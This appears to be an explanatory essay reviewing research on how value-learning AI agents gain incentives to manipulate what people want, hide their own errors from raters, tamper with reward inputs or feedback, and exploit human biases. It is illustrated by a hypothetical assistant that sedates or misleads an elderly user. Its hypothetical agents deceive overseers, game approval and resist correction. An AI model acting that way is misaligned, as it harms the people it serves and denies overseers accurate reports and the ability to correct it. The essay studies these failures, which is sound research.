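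The argument can hold even if software has little effect on an adult's values. The child changes neither parent and only picks which one to ask. Carroll and colleagues note that methods which learn from behaviour or ratings also pick up moods and passing temptations. An agent can therefore change what these methods record just by approaching people when they are tired, as Ruth's assistant did with the evening invitations. How much an agent can gain this way is an empirical question, and the argument fails in any setting where the agent's actions make no difference to what people want.

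### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the agent's starting point, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both. If the agent never asks a parent, the learning process gives it the average of the two reward functions.

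Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents. The standard agent takes its reward function from the first parent it asks. The other agent's reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent asked her, whether or not it does. They treat this second reward function as the correct one when they calculate how well the standard agent has done. Both agents learned by trial and error, in 1,000 separate training runs for each set-up.

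In one set-up, both agents can predict that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The comparison agent goes straight to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent walks to the mother, gets her answer, and walks back to the money, which takes five moves and leaves it with 9.5. It has to make the trip because its learning process switches fully to the banker reward function only when the mother's answer is in its history, even though it can predict that answer.

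In another set-up, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The comparison agent picks up the stethoscope and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The standard agent avoids both parents and goes for the money. Because it has not asked, half of its reward still comes from the banker function, so it calculates its reward as ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true score is −0.1, because the money is worth nothing under the doctor function. The result would be the same if the father were treated as the authority instead of the mother, since he would give the same answer.

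Ruth's assistant may likewise do better by not asking whether she still wants to walk to the shops, if it expects her to say yes and would have to act on her answer.

These experiments are very small, with only 36 possible states for each agent, and the learning rule was built in and known exactly. They show that an ordinary training method will find these strategies when the learning process rewards them, but they don't show how often the learning process rewards such strategies in larger systems.

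### Losing at chess on purpose

Making a process unriggable does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess on a side decided by a coin toss. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward function gives 1 when white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

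With or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of getting either reward function, so the process is unriggable. After the swap, however, an agent playing white earns its reward when white fails to win, and one playing black earns it when white wins. Losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one, so the agent takes the swap and then plays to lose. The test for rigging doesn't detect this because it measures only the overall probability of each reward function, not the circumstances in which the agent gets it.

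An assistant could similarly change what Ruth wants without changing how often she wants to go out. Suppose she wants to go out on half the days of the month, and a taxi is available on half the days. The assistant could try to make her want to go out on the days when a taxi is available, which would change her wants to suit what it can provide.

An uninfluenceable learning process rules out the chess trick, because the coin toss would determine the reward function and the agent could not reverse the link between them.

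The career example shows the same gap between the two properties. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either one gives an even chance of "banker", so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the outcome still depends on whom the child asks. On the grid, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to score 5.2 on average. If the mother is the authority, its true average is 2.45, while the comparison agent makes the longer trip to her and averages 5.0. This shortfall depends on treating the mother as the authority, which Armstrong and colleagues chose to do for the experiment.

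They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, along with a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. But constructing it may require reward functions that nobody would have chosen. In the example of the independent parents, the world where both would say "banker" gets one and a half times the reward function for "banker" minus half the one for "doctor". This formal equivalence does not make the chess player's behaviour any more acceptable.

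### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the career example the agent chooses between people who already disagree, but in an example from Carroll and colleagues it changes one person's mind. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in a "natural" state, in which he never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Seeing it puts him in an "influenced" state, in which he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing it. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his natural state.

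The system's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by what he wants at that moment. The first time it shows him a conspiracy theory, he is still in his natural state, so the action scores −100. From then on he is in the influenced state, and every further conspiracy theory scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore show him conspiracy theories at every step.

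This example illustrates all five premises. Bob's reward depends on what he has come to want, and the system can change that in one step. The influenced Bob is easy to please. The system takes the later gains into account, and the only drawback of the change is a single loss of 100.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about planning over long periods. Suppose a person's wants can be in one of two states, and a particular action moves her permanently from the first to the second. Suppose also that the system could get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal plan includes changing her. The system loses reward once by changing her but gains from the change at every later step, so over a long enough period the gain outweighs the loss, however large the loss is.

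The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who recovers when the system stops, although the arithmetic in his case is much the same. It assumes that the system values distant rewards as highly as immediate ones, so a system that discounts the future steeply might never make up the initial loss. It also does not address how hard it would be to find the right action in practice. Within those limits, it shows that a person's initial resistance will not protect her from a system that plans far enough ahead, if that resistance reduces the system's reward by only a fixed amount.

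### How far ahead the agent plans

An easy solution might be to build agents that plan only a step or two ahead. If only the next step counted, the agent's total would include just the loss of 100, and it would leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues agree that shortening the planning horizon (the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward) can help in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so an agent with a short horizon never carries them out in training. Other kinds are possible within the horizon, but it ends before they bring in enough reward to make up for what the agent loses by attempting them.

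But a recommender with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading clickbait headline gets a click now but disillusions the reader with the recommendations, so she gets less from them later. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait whenever the reader still trusts its recommendations, because the loss of trust comes later. One with a longer horizon counts that loss and offers ordinary news instead. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

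Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that learns to build an addictive habit in its users once its horizon is long enough for one to form.

Influence can become worthwhile for the agent at one horizon and stop being worthwhile at a longer one. In an artificial example of theirs, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step. It is possible but not worthwhile from two to five steps, worthwhile from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen on. They also construct a case in which every extra step changes whether influence is worthwhile. They do not expect such cases to be common in practice, but the examples rule out any general advice to make horizons short or long.

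It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video to maximise the user's total watch time in the session, which depends partly on what the system recommends next, but it did not plan those later recommendations. If engineers repeatedly deploy a system like this and retrain it on the results, each new version learns which videos lead to long sessions given how the previous version behaved. Carroll and colleagues argue that in a simple set-up this process should eventually produce the same behaviour as full long-term planning, and say that some practitioners are aware of this.

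An agent doesn't need an explicit theory of how people change, either. The agents on the grid had no model of the parents' minds. They tried actions, and training strengthened the ones that led to more reward. Trial and error can therefore produce an agent that changes people if changing them leads to more reward during training and the agent tries the actions that do so often enough.

Agents can also change people for reasons unrelated to easy wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, the agent will change them by achieving its objective. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, a term they apply whenever every optimal plan changes how a person's wants develop, compared with the agent doing nothing. Other researchers would call it an accidental side effect. The broader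 definition makes sense if the concern is what happens to people. But such an agent has no reason to push people in a particular direction or to compensate when they resist, whereas a value learner will do both, according to the argument from easy wants.

### People who mind being changed

Most people dislike being manipulated, and a good value learner should learn this too. Its goal would then include a reason not to change what people want. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because it relies on the ability that makes an agent a value learner.

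Bob's case already includes a dislike of this kind. His natural self scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, and the system goes ahead because the later gains are larger. One might reply that −100 is too mild, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his natural self should object more strongly the longer the system plans to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob, who wants the material, could raise his own scores to match, and the two would keep raising their scores in response to each other. The objection works only if the natural Bob's scores take priority, and the numbers alone give no reason why they should.

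People's dislike of being changed may not protect them if the agent judges each action by what they want at the time, because the agent can change that dislike too. After being influenced, Bob does not mind what the system has done to him, and he would object if it stopped.

This is partly due to the model that Carroll and colleagues use. In it, a person's reward function scores what the agent does but cannot directly score a change in what the person wants. They suggest that allowing this might better capture people's autonomy. Bob's reward function could then include a penalty for changing what he wants, separate from any penalty for conspiracy theories, and the agent could take it into account. If the penalty were large enough and the agent could not alter it, the argument would fail for that agent.

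The designers would still have to decide which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. At first she does not want nudges. Once she has been exercising, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the trainer in place of the recommender. Many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone but would be glad for the trainer to get Diana off the couch, although some would find the trainer paternalistic.

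A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a penalty large enough to protect Bob will also stop the trainer unless the agent has further information about which changes are legitimate. Ruth's request in March that the assistant keep nagging her about her exercises is such information, because she made it before the assistant had influenced her. Designers can therefore give a value learner a reason not to change people, but learning what people want does not guarantee that it will have one.

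### Fanatics and yes-men

The idea that some wants are easier to satisfy than others assumes that rewards for different wants can be compared. The child prefers banking because its reward is 10 and the reward for medicine is 1, but these numbers come from different reward functions, and it is not clear that they measure the same thing. If the designers multiplied the doctor's reward by ten, the child would have no reason to favour the mother, and it would ask the father because asking her carries a penalty.

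An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much can depend on such comparisons. A person can be in either of two states, and in both she would rather the agent did nothing than influence her. In her original state, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing her scores 0. In the changed state, doing nothing scores 25 and influencing her scores 20. If the agent does nothing for three steps, it collects 15. If it influences her twice and then does nothing, it collects 0, 20 and 25, which total 45. The agent therefore changes her because both actions score higher in the changed state, even though she opposes the influence before and after the change.

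Someone who thinks total satisfaction is what matters could accept this result and say the person is better off in the changed state. The same defence could be made in Bob's case. This defence assumes that satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that a score of 20 from one version of a person means the same as a score of 20 from another. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute both assumptions, and they also think the agent should leave a person alone when every version of her agrees that it should.

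Designers might try to remove the incentive by rescaling the reward functions so that none gives higher rewards than another. This can work in a particular case, as it does for the child, but the process remains riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent accept a sure loss under all of them. A well-chosen scale may hide the problem, but the problem can return when someone adjusts the rewards.

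Armstrong has also considered using this sensitivity to scale as a sign of manipulation. Suppose an agent can use drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda to give a person almost any set of values. If it scores well when it satisfies whatever she ends up wanting, it may turn her into a fanatic for whatever it can supply at the highest score. If the designers rescale the rewards a little, the agent may prefer to give her a different obsession. If the agent could not influence people, what it learned about her values would not change with the scale in this way. So if the values that people end up with depend closely on small details in how the designers wrote the agent's goal, the agent is probably shaping those values instead of learning them.

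Armstrong concluded that this test fails because the agent could instead produce a yes-man, who has no fixed obsession and agrees to whatever the agent suggests. A yes-man suits the agent under almost any scale, since it can suggest whatever scores highest at the time and he will approve. The test would not detect him, because small changes in the rewards would not change the kind of person the agent would produce. Rescaling would not remove the incentive to create him either. For an agent that aims to satisfy people's later choices, the easiest person to satisfy may be one who has few wants of her own and approves of what she is offered, as Ruth does when she is sedated and nods at the soup.

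## When the learner assumes that preferences are fixed

Designers can have an agent assume that its actions cannot change what a person wants, as in the standard assistance game. The agent should then have no reason to try to change her preferences.

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that such an agent might still push people into confirming whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, replied with an example. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving it to her is worth 5 if she does and −5 if she doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The agent also assumes that, whatever it does, she will afterwards report her preference correctly 80% of the time. Giving her heroin therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent expects her answer to be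 no more informative than if it had withheld the drug. It therefore withholds the drug, so its mistake about how heroin would affect her answer does no harm.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, made the point more generally. An agent that does not recognise that its actions affect what people say will not choose actions for that effect, and one that does recognise this will not treat what they say as evidence of what they wanted all along. He could not construct any agent that updated its beliefs in the standard way and still behaved as Armstrong feared.

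Taylor suspected that Armstrong had given his agent two inconsistent models, one for predicting what people do and another for inferring what they want. Armstrong answered that the two could be consistent if the agent assumed that people are rational. If someone points a gun at a person and orders her to say that she is happy, an agent that assumes this will conclude that she likes being threatened in this way. It can predict the effect of the threat perfectly and still treat her answer as evidence of what she wants.

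### Heroin for those who have had it

In *Heroin model*, Armstrong works this out for an agent whose only decision is whether to force heroin on a person. The person can then do one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. She will strongly seek it if the agent has forced it on her, and mildly avoid it otherwise. Her action has negligible value in itself, but it gives the agent evidence about her preferences.

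The agent assumes that she has a fixed preference and acts on it rationally. It considers simple preferences and also conditional ones, which depend on whether it forces the drug on her. The table shows illustrative scores for four of them.

| The person's preference | Score if the agent forces heroin | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants to avoid heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly wants to avoid heroin | −1 | 1 |
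| Strongly wants heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly wants heroin if forced to take it, mildly wants to avoid it if not | 2 | 1 |

At first, the agent does not know how she will behave. It has a rough idea that people think heroin is bad, and it considers complicated preferences less likely than simple ones, so it gives a probability of 0.45 to each of the first two rows. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to the third row, the expected score would be 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15 for forcing heroin on her and 1.15 for leaving her alone. The agent therefore leaves her alone.

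Now suppose the agent learns exactly how she would react to either action before it decides. Of the preferences it considers, only the one in the last row would lead a rational person to behave like this. Forcing heroin on her now scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the agent forces the drug on her.

As far as the agent can tell, it has not changed what she wants. It believes she always had a conditional preference, which it discovered and satisfied. Its learning process even counts as uninfluenceable, because each possible world fixes a single preference that the agent cannot alter. The agent's error is in how it connects her preferences to her actions. In Armstrong's view, forced heroin overrides whatever the person wanted before. An agent that knew this would expect her to seek more heroin regardless of her original preference, so it would learn nothing from her reaction and would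 continue to leave her alone.

The agent cannot discover this error by watching her, because any behaviour is rational for someone with sufficiently complicated preferences. Predicting her behaviour better does not help either, and in this case it leads the agent to do harm. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake if it learned that she asks to go to the shops when she is alert and accepts soup when it has sedated her. It might conclude that she has always wanted the shops if alert and soup if sedated, and soup is much easier to provide.

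Commenters pointed out that some conditional preferences are sensible. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. A reasonable person would avoid it until she had taken it once, and seek it from then on. Another replaced the heroin with a single sock: once the person has it, she looks for a second one. Her behaviour has the same structure as the addict's, but nobody would say that the sock had overridden her values. Designers therefore have to tell the agent which changes in behaviour reflect a person's values, and can't solve the problem by forbidding it to infer conditional preferences.

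### Taylor's constant

In the discussion under *Heroin model*, Taylor objected that the person's behaviour does not support the scores in the last row. If the same conditional preference scored forced heroin 1,000 lower, forcing the drug would score −998 and leaving her alone would still score 1, so the agent would leave her alone. But a person with this preference would behave the same as one with the original. She would still want more heroin if the agent had already forced it on her, and would still mildly avoid it if the agent had not. She never gets to choose between being forced and being left alone, so her behaviour does not show which she prefers. The agent could learn either version, depending on the probabilities it started with, and Taylor concluded that the model leaves the agent's behaviour undefined.

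Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses it in an equation:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a person in situation s takes action a, and Q(s, a) is how much that action is worth to her, including what follows from it. Her choices show only the differences in value between the actions available in that situation. Adding 1,000 to the value of every action in that situation would not change her choices. Being forced to take heroin and being left alone put her in different situations, so her choices within each do not show which situation is better for her.

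Taylor also considered how the agent could get the missing information. Suppose that some event X happens whenever the agent gives a person heroin, and that the person can also affect whether X happens. A rational person will try to cause X if her life is better with it and prevent X if her life is worse with it. If she does neither, the natural conclusion is that she values life with and without X about equally, so the agent has no reason to cause X. Taylor could not find a version of the model in which the agent manipulates people to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

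Armstrong accepted that choices do not reveal the constant, but replied that comparing any preferences requires a common scale, and asked whether one could also be found for the two halves of a conditional preference. With such a scale, he said, the agent does choose the half that is easier to satisfy. In his original version, the agent estimated the size of a reward from how hard the person worked to get it, so strong craving after forced heroin would count as evidence of a large reward. Taylor asked why craving should show that having heroin is very good for the person, when it might equally show that being without it is very bad, and Armstrong called this a good point.

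They also disagreed about whether the agent was making the person easier to satisfy. Taylor noted that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the agent could supply. An agent whose only aim was to give people easily satisfied preferences would make them want something already true, such as that light travels faster than 100 metres per second. Armstrong thought that heroin was a first step towards this. Once the person was addicted, the agent could ask whether her true reward function was r and offer her heroin for saying yes. If it assumed that she answered rationally, it could then conclude that her reward function was whatever r it chose. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would contain a visible flaw, because r and r − 1,000 would still be indistinguishable.

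Taylor's objection succeeds against the claim that the agent will force the drug on the person. That claim depends on treating a strong want satisfied in one situation as worth more than a mild want satisfied in another, and the person's behaviour cannot confirm this. For the same reason, assuming that preferences are fixed does not guarantee that the agent will leave the person alone. Taylor's proposal for finding the constant also requires a person who knows what is happening and can do something about it. Ruth does not know that her assistant is giving her extra doses, so she does nothing to prevent them, and the assistant could take this to mean that she doesn't mind.

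### Telling wants from mistakes

Since the heroin agent wrongly assumes that people are rational, designers might have it learn how people err as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent cannot learn both from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. For any reward function, some planner will produce the behaviour that the agent observes. For example, one planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

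Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his might be even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he probably will. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. Anyone who knew her could probably find out which it was by watching her on other occasions, but they would be relying on many assumptions about how people think.

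More observation cannot replace these assumptions. The proof assumes the agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her further would teach it nothing. Without some assumption about her planner, the agent cannot rule out reward functions under which its own plan would do very badly. For any plan it chooses, there is at least one such reward function under which the plan falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

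When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some absurd pairs rank among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. In another, all she wants at any moment is to do exactly what she is doing. A program that already produces her behaviour needs little extra code to produce either pair.

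Every sensible pair of planner and reward function has a counterpart with the opposite reward function. The counterpart's planner reverses that function before acting on it, so the behaviour is the same. The reversal takes very little code, so the counterpart is about as simple as the original. An agent that accepted the counterpart would work against everything the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. This suggests that a sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated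 too, and a sensible pair might still be the shortest way to produce it, though its mirror image would be almost as short.

People nevertheless infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as wanting something or as making a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you. The heroin agent lacks the assumption that a craving it has forced on someone is not evidence of what that person wanted before.

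*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) is one attempt to teach machines how wants lead to behaviour, using examples where the reward function is already known. To correct the heroin agent, the examples would have to include people whose wants had been overridden, along with what they wanted beforehand. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several methods for learning people's errors assume that the way a person behaves stays the same over time. That assumption is least safe when the agent may be changing the person.

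Even an agent that had correctly separated a person's wants from her mistakes might have a reason to override her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can either leave a person alone or replace her behavior. If she pursues her goals imperfectly, the agent always does better by replacing her behavior, if only with behavior that pursues the same goals perfectly. For example, Ruth wants to walk to the shops but skips her exercises on cold mornings. An assistant that could remove her reluctance would get her walking sooner, and this model gives it no reason not to. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

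### What a recommender does with people's weaknesses

A value learner that uses behaviour as evidence needs some account of people's mistakes, but a system with a different goal could use the same account to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong explore this with a simulated recommender that chooses one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones. Its goal is for the user to watch the video to the end. Five numbers describe how a video rates on things the user might value, such as its genre and storyline, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Five matching numbers describe what the user likes, and another five describe which tricks work on them. The chance that the user finishes the video is

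e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², and doing something else instead is worth 0. A video therefore benefits the user only if it is a close match for their preferences, however well its tricks work.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew the users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them with an average reward of about −2.4. For comparison, a system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got users to finish only about 46% of its videos, but their average reward was about +3.

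Two other recommenders each started with half of this information, one with users' preferences and the other with their weaknesses, and learned the rest from what users watched. They were equally good at getting people to finish videos, but the one that started with preferences did users less harm. It began by recommending fairly suitable videos and became worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses exploited them as much as it could at first, and became less harmful as it learned what users liked.

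Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than knowledge of their values. An AI that knows only what people value has to offer them something worthwhile to achieve its goals, while one that knows only their irrationalities can do nothing but exploit them. They therefore recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then inferring their values from behaviour.

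The simulation gives limited support for this conclusion, because Gorman and Armstrong chose a reward that depends on preferences alone. It also shows that the advantage of knowing preferences at the start fades. As they learned more, all the recommenders that aimed to get videos watched moved towards the same result of about −2.4. In the long run, users did better only with the system that had a different goal. None of the others was a value learner, so the simulation shows how a system with another aim might use what it learns about people. It does not test whether knowledge of human error would make a value learner dangerous, and the heroin agent did harm because it had too little of that knowledge.

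Learning values directly also requires normative assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong think that nobody could write out a complete list by hand. They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise them. Until the developers finish, the AI will pursue an incomplete version of what people value, and a powerful AI may resist further corrections.

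## Why a learner may control what people see

People choose and rate things based on what they perceive, so an agent can often get the choice or rating it needs by arranging the evidence, without changing the world or the person's values. For example, Ruth might want to walk to the shops all summer, but her assistant could keep her at home by falsely telling her each morning that the lift in her building is out of order. She would then choose to have her groceries delivered, and the assistant would deliver them.

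### Hiding, inventing, burying and tampering

The assistant could do this in at least four ways. It can hide a fact, such as a friend's invitation. It can invent one, such as the broken lift. It can overwhelm her attention by putting the invitation on the ninth page of a daily bulletin. It can interfere with her senses or instruments, for example by turning down her hearing aid before her daughter rings or resetting the step counter she uses to judge her recovery.

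A safeguard against one of these may not work against the others. Ruth can catch the invented claim about the lift by asking a neighbour, but she has no reason to ask about an invitation she has never heard of. A rule that the assistant must disclose everything would still allow the nine-page bulletin. Interference can be even harder to catch because it may affect whatever she would use to check.

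Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the inputs to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. In their running example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. Making a rock register as a diamond would be tampering with the inputs, because the rule for awarding points would still be correct but would receive false information. The agent could instead rewrite the rule, or engage in feedback tampering by corrupting the feedback people use to train the rule. One of their hypothetical agents is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, and gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction.

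If Ruth's approval is the reward, the story about the lift is input tampering, because she reasons soundly from a false premise. An assistant that altered her ratings after she gave them would be tampering with feedback. Designers can store the ratings where the assistant cannot reach them, but that does not protect what she sees before she rates. The two problems also overlap when ratings train a reward model. If people mistake failures for successes and approve of them, the model learns to score those failures highly, and will keep doing so even when no person is rating the results.

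When Ruth's approval is the assistant's reward, the assistant's decisions can affect that reward by changing what she sees. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram of such causal paths can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists, because that depends on how much the agent would gain.

### Seventy successes, a hundred approvals

Suppose the assistant renews Ruth's prescriptions online and succeeds 70% of the time. When a renewal fails, an error appears on her screen. She approves of each job unless she sees an error. The assistant gets 70% approval if it leaves the errors visible and 100% if it hides them, although Ruth runs out of tablets just as often. If it can only put the error in a long report, where she finds it one time in three, it gets 90%.

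Hiding errors also removes the reward for doing better. An assistant with visible errors would gain ten points of approval by raising its success rate to 80%. Once it hides them, it gains nothing by improving, because Ruth already approves of everything.

Now suppose Ruth begins to suspect this. She scores each job from 0 to 100 by how likely she thinks it is to have worked, and she gives a probability of *s* to having an assistant that hides errors. A success always leaves the screen clear, but a failure does so only if the assistant hides errors. A clear screen should therefore make her this confident that the job worked:

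0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*s*)

| Her suspicion, *s* | Score for a clear screen | Average if errors are visible | Average if errors are hidden | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 87.5 | 61.25 | 87.5 | 26.25 |
| 1 | 70 | 49 | 70 | 21 |

Her suspicion reduces the gain from hiding errors but does not eliminate it, because it also lowers the score of an honest assistant's successes. If she approved only when she was at least 90% sure, a suspicion above about 26% would make her reject every clear screen. Hiding errors would then gain nothing, but an honest assistant would get no approval either, so it would have a reason to put effort into proving its successes to her.

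The gain vanishes if Ruth knows which kind of assistant she has. If she knows that it shows errors, a clear screen scores 100 and the average is 70. If she knows that it hides them, every screen scores 70, so the average is the same. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derive a general version of this result for a person who reasons perfectly about the world and knows exactly how the agent behaves, a case they call unrealistic.

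### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues study training from human ratings when the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater compares two records of an agent's work, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one she believes went better. The standard method treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to do what looks best to her.

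For any course of events, let G be its true value to the rater and G_obs the value it appears to have. Her overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and her underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with one that behaves in the truly best way:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained agent makes the rater overestimate its work more on average, and its work looks better to her.
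- *Overjustification*: the trained agent makes her underestimate its work less on average, but its work is truly worth less.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because it involves telling people more. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a doctoral student meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next, but uses all of it to show how much work they did. The adviser ends up better informed, but the meeting is less useful.

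These failures are provably hard to avoid. Suppose the training favours a way of behaving that is not truly best and would reject one that is. If events fully determine what the rater sees, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of the two failures compared with the best one.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and concealing the failure subtracts a further *r* because people dislike concealment. The log of a concealed failure looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after installing the driver.

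Suppose that attempts succeed half the time and that *r* is 5. An attempt with full logging is worth 1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 3.5, and an attempt that conceals any failure is worth 1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 1. But if the rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she marks it down by 2 instead of 10. The concealing agent then seems worth 5, so training selects it. In general, training selects concealment when she puts that chance below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here.

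Raising her suspicion to 60% leads training to produce an agent that keeps the log open. But suspicion can also do harm. If attempts succeed only 30% of the time, an openly logged attempt is worth 0.5, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. To a suspicious rater, however, stopping looks like a concealed failure and seems to be worth −5. Training therefore produces an agent that makes the logged attempt, which is a case of overjustification.

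Lang and colleagues tested these examples only in very small simulations with an artificial rater. They also tried giving the learning method information about what the rater could see and what she would believe. In four cases where the ordinary method failed, the informed method found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The remaining difficulty resembles Taylor's objection to the heroin model. When CUDA installs successfully, the rater sees the same thing whether or not the agent was ready to conceal a failure, so the method cannot learn from her ratings how differently she values the two cases.

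*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this remedy. It discusses a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. If the designers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the rating as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features that the person thinks are present, which is more realistic than assuming the person has a belief about every detail of what happened. Their work is theoretical, and it leaves some ambiguity about what people value unless those people's beliefs are varied enough. A good model of what evaluators fail to notice would also help an agent that wanted to deceive them.

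### When an agent with the right goal withholds information

An agent that cares about a person's outcomes rather than her approval will often want to show her its errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running it, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. The best agent therefore turns logging on.

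An agent that learns human values still sometimes has a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observation if another available action would have the same effects on the world and give the person more information. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows how the agent behaves can still form accurate beliefs, though she will be less certain.

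An agent may have reason to interfere when it knows something it cannot convey any other way. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the agent knows which ones will work on her machine. It cannot send her a message, but it can delete the versions that will not work from the list. Each deletion on its own removes information, but a person who knows the agent's rule learns from the shortened list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the agent does not need to delete anything if it can send her messages without penalty and she understands them perfectly, but they doubt that real messages meet these conditions.

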